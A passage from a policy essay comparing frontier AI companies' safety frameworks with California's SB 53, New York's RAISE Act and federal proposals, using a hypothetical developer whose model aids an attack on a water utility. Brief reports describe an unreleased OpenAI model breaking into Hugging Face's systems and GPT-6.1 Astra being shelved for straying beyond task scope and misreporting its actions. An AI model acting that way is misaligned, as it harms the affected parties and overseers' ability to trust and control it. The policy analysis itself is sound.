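| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage the risks | No separate section |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

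New York's disclosure statement resembles the registration that Altman offered the Senate in 2023 as an alternative to licensing. A large developer must file one to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the law mainly requires it to list owners and contacts, so officials would learn who owns Northgate rather than what Heron can do. The new office may matter more. It can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could ask for more detail without another law.

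The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to write a framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code.

### What the companies asked of the White House in March 2025

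In February 2025, nearly eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google replied the next month, asking for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models.

OpenAI's submission, by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed that companies could work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis, letting officials test their models and learn about the risks. In return, participating companies would receive protection from liability, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

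Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier, and that most leading labs had already agreed to similar cooperation under President Biden. Under OpenAI's plan, if federal testers found that six volunteers had got past the safeguards on Northgate's model Heron, Northgate could still release it, and California would no longer have the power to object.

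Lehane argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, which would help China. That is probably true, but any federal law would have the same problem. His argument therefore supports reducing companies' duties in general more than moving those duties to federal law.

Google (2025) also wanted Washington to pre-empt state laws that affect frontier models, so that developers would face one national framework focused on security. It still preferred that regulators oversee particular applications through each industry's existing rules. In March 2024, it had told the Commerce Department that the government had a crucial role in defining thresholds for dangerous models. It now wrote that agreed technical standards may often be better than thresholds in law, because standards keep up with the technology.

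Anthropic (2025) asked mainly for better government testing, stronger export controls and more secure labs. It wanted to keep the US AI Safety Institute and have NIST develop national security tests with the companies. Citing its October 2024 essay, it wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, but it did not say how much evidence would make testing compulsory. Pre-emption was not among its main requests.

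The companies' actions on the state laws did not always match these requests. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, since SB 53 lets the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed it, but also called for a federal one.

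Google wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) that it had supported state legislation requiring frameworks and incident reports. It had also asked the federal government to override such laws. These positions are compatible if Google saw state laws as temporary, but a state legislator could reasonably wonder how long its support would last.

### Pre-emption since then

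President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lehane had conceded in a footnote to his request that pre-emption would require an act of Congress.

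The most serious attempt at such an act came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading labs, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

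The draft might have been stricter for Northgate than SB 53, which requires no audits, depending on whether the auditors could judge Heron's safety or only check Northgate's paperwork. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed it, and both state laws still stood.

### Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025

In July 2025, days after the Senate dropped the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic published a more precise case for transparency. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) presented that case in a form suitable for a federal, state or international law.

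Anthropic's proposal specified which companies a law should cover, which the October 2024 essay had left open. Anthropic wanted to exempt small developers, and suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Large developers would have to publish a framework, certify that they were following it, and publish test results with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported a lie.

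But Anthropic's July proposal left out the incentives against weak policies that the company had asked for nine months earlier. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. Nothing in the proposal would clearly have stopped Northgate from openly raising its alarm level from five volunteers to fifteen. The proposal also didn't require frameworks to cover hacking, so Northgate could have left the water supply out of its framework.

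Anthropic gave a good reason to make a voluntary practice mandatory. Companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful, when the public needed them most. SB 53 imposed the requirement two months later, for companies above a higher revenue cutoff than Anthropic had suggested.

### The Advanced AI Framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) asked for far more in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for legislation that does not replace the Responsible Scaling Policy. A second part of the proposal covers how society could prepare for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

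The duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's figure, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web expected this to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Both of Heron's training runs would exceed the compute threshold even without fine-tuning. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capability.

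Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Heron's attack on the water supply seems to fall under cyber operations, even if an amateur directs it. However, Anthropic also recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. A legislator who copied that definition word for word would reproduce the gap in California's law.

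Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start hiring at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish a review. Northgate's evaluator could write that thirty volunteers were too few, or that the risk was higher than Northgate admitted. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random.

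Anthropic proposed fines that would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, but it gave no rate. If Northgate earned $5 billion a year and the fine was 1 percent, it would pay $50 million. Lying to save $20 million would no longer be worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeded 40 percent.

Anthropic offered legislators several options for giving an agency power to block a model. The agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

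The last of those violations concerns models "as deployed", and Anthropic did not ask that an evaluator approve each model before launch. Northgate might therefore be able to release Heron first and deal with the agency afterward. This arrangement is closer to the recalls Russell proposed to the Senate in 2023 than to the licence Altman proposed, although the agency could keep Heron's successor off the market.

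Anthropic also suggested several limits on the agency. The agency might have to go to court for any penalty, treat all developers alike, and rely on the listed violations instead of its own view of the risk. Under the last limit, officials who thought Heron was dangerous could not act if Northgate and a competent evaluator had both called it safe. This limit protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it makes the choice of evaluator extremely important.

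### Why Anthropic went beyond publication

Anthropic's two main reasons were that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI and that "self-assessment is not enough". It also cited the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had found. It expected AI to improve rapidly within months and wanted governance to keep pace.

In an essay published the same day, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, essential technologies that governments regulate because they can kill people. "It is time to go beyond transparency," he wrote, according to Quartz. He had also compared AI to aircraft in his 2023 Senate testimony, so what had changed by 2026 was mostly how urgent he thought binding rules were and how likely legislators seemed to him to pass them.

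The new proposal filled in much of what Anthropic had left vague in October 2024.

| | October 2024 essay | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Not specified | Developers above set levels of compute and of revenue or spending |
| What they publish | Framework and risk evaluations of each new generation of models | The same, plus risk reports at least every six months |
| How much detail | "High level" description of thresholds | Enough for outsiders to reach a similar conclusion about the risk |
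| Who checks | "Some mechanism" | Independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| What discourages weak policies | Four possible approaches | Evaluator's criticism, and possible action by the agency if the risk is significant |
| Penalties | None suggested | Scaled to global revenue, but no rate |
| Power to stop a model | None requested | Several options, with limits |
| Pre-emption of state law | Possible, with no conditions | Only by a federal law at least as strong, and only for the same functions |

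Anthropic still did not set a pass mark, and it left the evaluator to judge which risks are significant. But an evaluator who has to defend that judgment in public is a real improvement on a company evaluating itself.

It had also changed its position on whistleblowers since its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The 2026 framework protects contractors as well as employees, and covers any activity that poses a serious risk to public safety.

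### Cost, competition and competence

Cost is a fair objection to requiring two risk reports a year, an outside evaluator and regular security tests. Suppose they cost Northgate $10 million a year. At that cost, a company that just met the revenue threshold would spend 2 percent of its AI revenue on them, and one that qualified through research spending would add less than 1 percent to its research budget. Those amounts are tolerable for preventing a catastrophe, and small developers would pay nothing.

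The exemption also weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep out new competitors, but does not remove it. Anthropic already published much of what the law would require, so a large rival with weaker practices would have more work to do. The Next Web noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted, so it had commercial and political reasons to look responsible. These are reasons to read the proposal carefully, but its requirements would also apply to Anthropic.

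Google's June 2026 paper contained the most developed alternative to a government regulator. It argued that frontier AI moves too fast for traditional bureaucracy, and proposed a private body, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, that could pay market salaries to attract experts. It compared this body to FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. In 2023, Google had wanted existing regulators to do most of the regulating, but by 2026 it had accepted that frontier models need a specialist body.

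The body Google proposed would first audit each year whether companies follow their own frameworks, then move on to substantive safety standards as these became available. Developers could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the body in confidence. If Northgate's framework allowed six successes, Heron would pass an audit against that framework, and the public would never see the result.

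Anthropic responded to doubts about government competence by proposing that outside evaluators make most of the technical judgments, with the agency stepping in only when the evaluators found a problem or had not done their job. Officials would have less to do, but Anthropic admitted that a mature group of independent evaluators did not yet exist and proposed public or pooled funding to build one. Six months is a short time to find people who can examine Heron properly, particularly if the AI companies are still hiring most of them.

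## Whether the frameworks held up as models for rules

When the companies offered their practices to lawmakers, their case depended on three claims: that a safety framework constrains real decisions, that a company can follow one and stay competitive, and that outsiders can tell whether it does. Anthropic had admitted in October 2024 that outsiders could not yet tell, and wanted a law to change that. Over the next two years, the companies rewrote their frameworks, and several launches tested the three claims.

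### What Anthropic kept and dropped

In its October 2024 RSP, Anthropic retained its central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also added a requirement to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it.

But Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer between its warning threshold and real danger with informal forecasts, because it thought the science was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. Anthropic is probably right about the science, but an informal forecast is much harder for a regulator to check than a sixfold buffer.

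Anthropic also widened its escape clause. The 2023 version had allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

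Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below, which a defender of the policy had called "an IOU" in 2023. On 14 May, it stopped requiring its level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first of its models to trigger level 3 protections, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

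Anthropic said that the biological threat came mostly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic settled the question shortly before it would need the answer.

Version 3, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had amended it four times by July.

| | October 2024 | Version 3, as amended to July 2026 |
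|---|---|---|
| Level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required above the threshold | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Required, subject to the escape clause | Dropped as a general rule; delay promised only in two competitive situations |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected for models that greatly speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry, but not promised |
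| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | Removed |
| Public account of the risks | Summaries when Anthropic deployed a model | Risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | Kept, with review of risk reports in limited cases |
| Anonymous channel for staff to report breaches | Required | Kept |

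Both competitive situations involve models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own model if necessary. Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic wrote that it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

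The change in version 3 goes further than the 2024 escape clause because Anthropic could now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the old clause applied when somebody else was reaching one without safeguards.

The RSP also no longer mentions the kind of attack that Heron makes possible. In June 2026, four months after the rewrite, Anthropic asked legislators to require large developers to test for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, but a legislator who modeled a law on the RSP alone would have left out a danger that Anthropic wanted the law to cover.

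### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the basic sequence of tests and safeguards. A model that reached "high" capability still needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "critical" capability also needed them during development. The company's leadership still made the decisions, and a board committee oversaw them.

OpenAI's 2023 framework required safeguards to bring a model's risk score down to "medium". The rewritten framework instead required them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would judge whether they did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, said it was very unclear what level of assurance against misuse would suffice.

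OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company would handle them through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research subjects, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. It also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work.

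The revision also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a "high" or "critical" system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, but they still give Northgate a lot of discretion. If a rival sold a model that helped fifteen of thirty volunteers seize a water utility's controls, Northgate could raise its limit for Heron from two to fourteen and still be more protective than the rival. The only other constraint would be Northgate's own judgment about the overall risk.

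### Can a company's own rule be a prototype?

Critics objected that a rule is a poor model for law if its author can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz wrote that people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder between labs and with governments. He quoted Oliver Habryka, the critic from the 2023 dispute over RSPs, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz still thought it better for Anthropic to abandon the commitments openly than to break them quietly later.

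The companies had always said they would revise their policies. OpenAI called its first Preparedness Framework "a living document", and Anthropic used the same phrase for its RSP. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the RSP, made the fullest defense of revising them in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 and had expected companies to improve on their first attempts. He thought rigid promises could tie a company to measures that turned out to do little for safety. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally.

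Revision is a good general defense of treating the frameworks as prototypes for rules. Engineers build prototypes to find faults, and a law that made the RSP of September 2023 permanent would have made its faults permanent too. But legislators also revise laws, usually in public and after hearing from people who disagree. Anthropic makes its own changes to the RSP and may announce them on the day they take effect. The revisions are therefore better evidence of what a company finds burdensome than of what the public needs.

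Karnofsky thought version 3 might lead regulators to conclude that companies' ideas about safety were empty talk, since the companies did not plan to follow them unilaterally, or that regulators could not leave safety to the companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.

The new laws have only partly solved the problem. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether California could punish a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary framework.

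### Decisions that the frameworks changed

The best evidence that a framework can constrain a company comes from Anthropic's level 3 safeguards. To meet its own standard, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. Many departments had to cooperate, because the filters cost money to run and sometimes blocked harmless requests from customers. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the RSP. He was defending a policy he had worked on, but his account is more credible because he also said he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

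The RSP worked less well for the higher levels. Karnofsky wrote that saying a model had crossed the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. Legislators should still take this as a warning against letting a developer decide whether its own model has crossed a threshold that would require the developer to pause or slow its work.

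Anthropic never paused for lack of security. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the company's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the odds were close to zero, according to Mowshowitz.

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for hacking. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

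OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet confirmed Astra's level, and that the new controls were the safeguards the framework called for. But OpenAI wrote those controls itself and decided which work satisfied them. In 2025, it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

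OpenAI did slow down, however. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The framework was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

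OpenAI later confirmed that Astra was the first model it had rated critical. *Path to Astra* said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest hacking tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The framework had not stopped any launch in 2023, so its effect on OpenAI's most valuable work in 2026 was a change.

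In late September, OpenAI went further and shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of an authorized task and the other on reporting what it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. Reuters also reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal.

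This is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch after a bad safety test. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because OpenAI did not publicly tie the decision to a threshold in it. To require the same decision of Northgate, a regulator would need to know how much worse than its predecessor a model may be, and OpenAI's public explanation gave no number.

### The cost of keeping the promises

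Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had put the Level 3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It doubted that it could do the same at higher levels, where it might have to protect model weights from the most capable governments. It cited research by RAND, a think tank, which found that security good enough to stop such attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

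OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its August measures. It estimated that monitoring its models added about 20 percent to the computing used to run them. If Northgate spent $50 million on running Heron during training and tests, monitoring would cost another $10 million. A leading company can pay that, but a two-week pause is little evidence of whether it could survive a year-long one.

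Executives had become openly doubtful about that. One at Anthropic told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Karnofsky did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. The companies' experience supports the second claim for safeguards that cost money, but not for those that require a long delay.

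GovAI, a research organization, concluded in its review of version 3 that if acting alone put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic did so that June, when it proposed giving governments the power to block a model.

### What outsiders could see

A company and its critics can easily disagree about whether it has kept a promise, as they did over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google had agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organizations had tested them. It released the model without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. A six-page version followed three weeks later, and a longer report appeared in late June, Fortune reported.

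In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that the first card lacked substantive detail about outside tests and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute had tested the model.

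Google had called the March version a preview and promised a detailed report once the finished models were fully available. The lawmakers asked it to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it. They had the better argument, since calling a dangerous model a preview does not reduce the danger. A law can settle such disputes by defining release and setting a deadline for the report.

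*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their compliance with the eight commitments of 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company could protect its weights well and still score zero because it had said nothing about how it did so, and it has good reason not to publish every detail of its security. But the public cannot tell that company from one that protects its weights poorly. This is a discouraging result for the third claim.

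*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Few companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said clearly what capability would make them pause.

Amodei had suggested in 2023 that governments take the best parts of several companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues estimated that a company doing roughly that, by adopting every best practice already found in the twelve frameworks, would score 52 percent. The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and a nuclear plant may be too demanding a comparison for such a young field. Even so, legislators who wanted rules as strict as those in other dangerous industries would have to find about half of them outside the frameworks.

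In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each and Google DeepMind a C. All of these assessments came out before version 3 of the RSP, so they do not show whether that version's risk reports make up for the lost promise to pause.

The risk reports do tell outsiders more, especially about models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. If Northgate copied this arrangement, an inspector could confirm that it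 had written a report on Heron without asking whether thirty volunteers were enough.

### Research on regulatory capture

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information.

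The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals at the expense of others. Their concern differs from the accusation made by Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks, who feared strict rules that would protect large companies from competition. The laws that passed fit the experts' concern better. SB 53 requires little that Anthropic was not already doing, and newcomers below the law's size limits are exempt from most of its duties.

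Karnofsky described how this can happen without any deception. He had found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, which makes it much easier to require what companies already do. A legislator who asks only what is feasible will then write a law that closely resembles current practice. Because the companies decide what current practice is, they help set the legislative agenda, even if everyone involved sincerely wants AI to be safe.

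Seventeen interviews can show how companies might influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The experts reported what they had seen or believed, and a different group might have stressed other channels of influence. The study also cannot show what Congress or California would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

Motive is even harder to establish. When Anthropic asked California to limit enforcement before harm occurred, it may have been protecting its business, or it may have thought that officials would choose the wrong tests. The letter would have looked much the same in either case. OpenAI's retreat from licensing is more suspicious, because it came as opposition to regulation grew and the company never fully explained it. But OpenAI may also have changed its mind or given up hope of getting licensing adopted.

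Comparing what a company says in public with what it asks for in private would provide better evidence. TIME did this with OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. Congress could go further because it can subpoena internal messages and question executives under oath about why a particular clause mattered to them.
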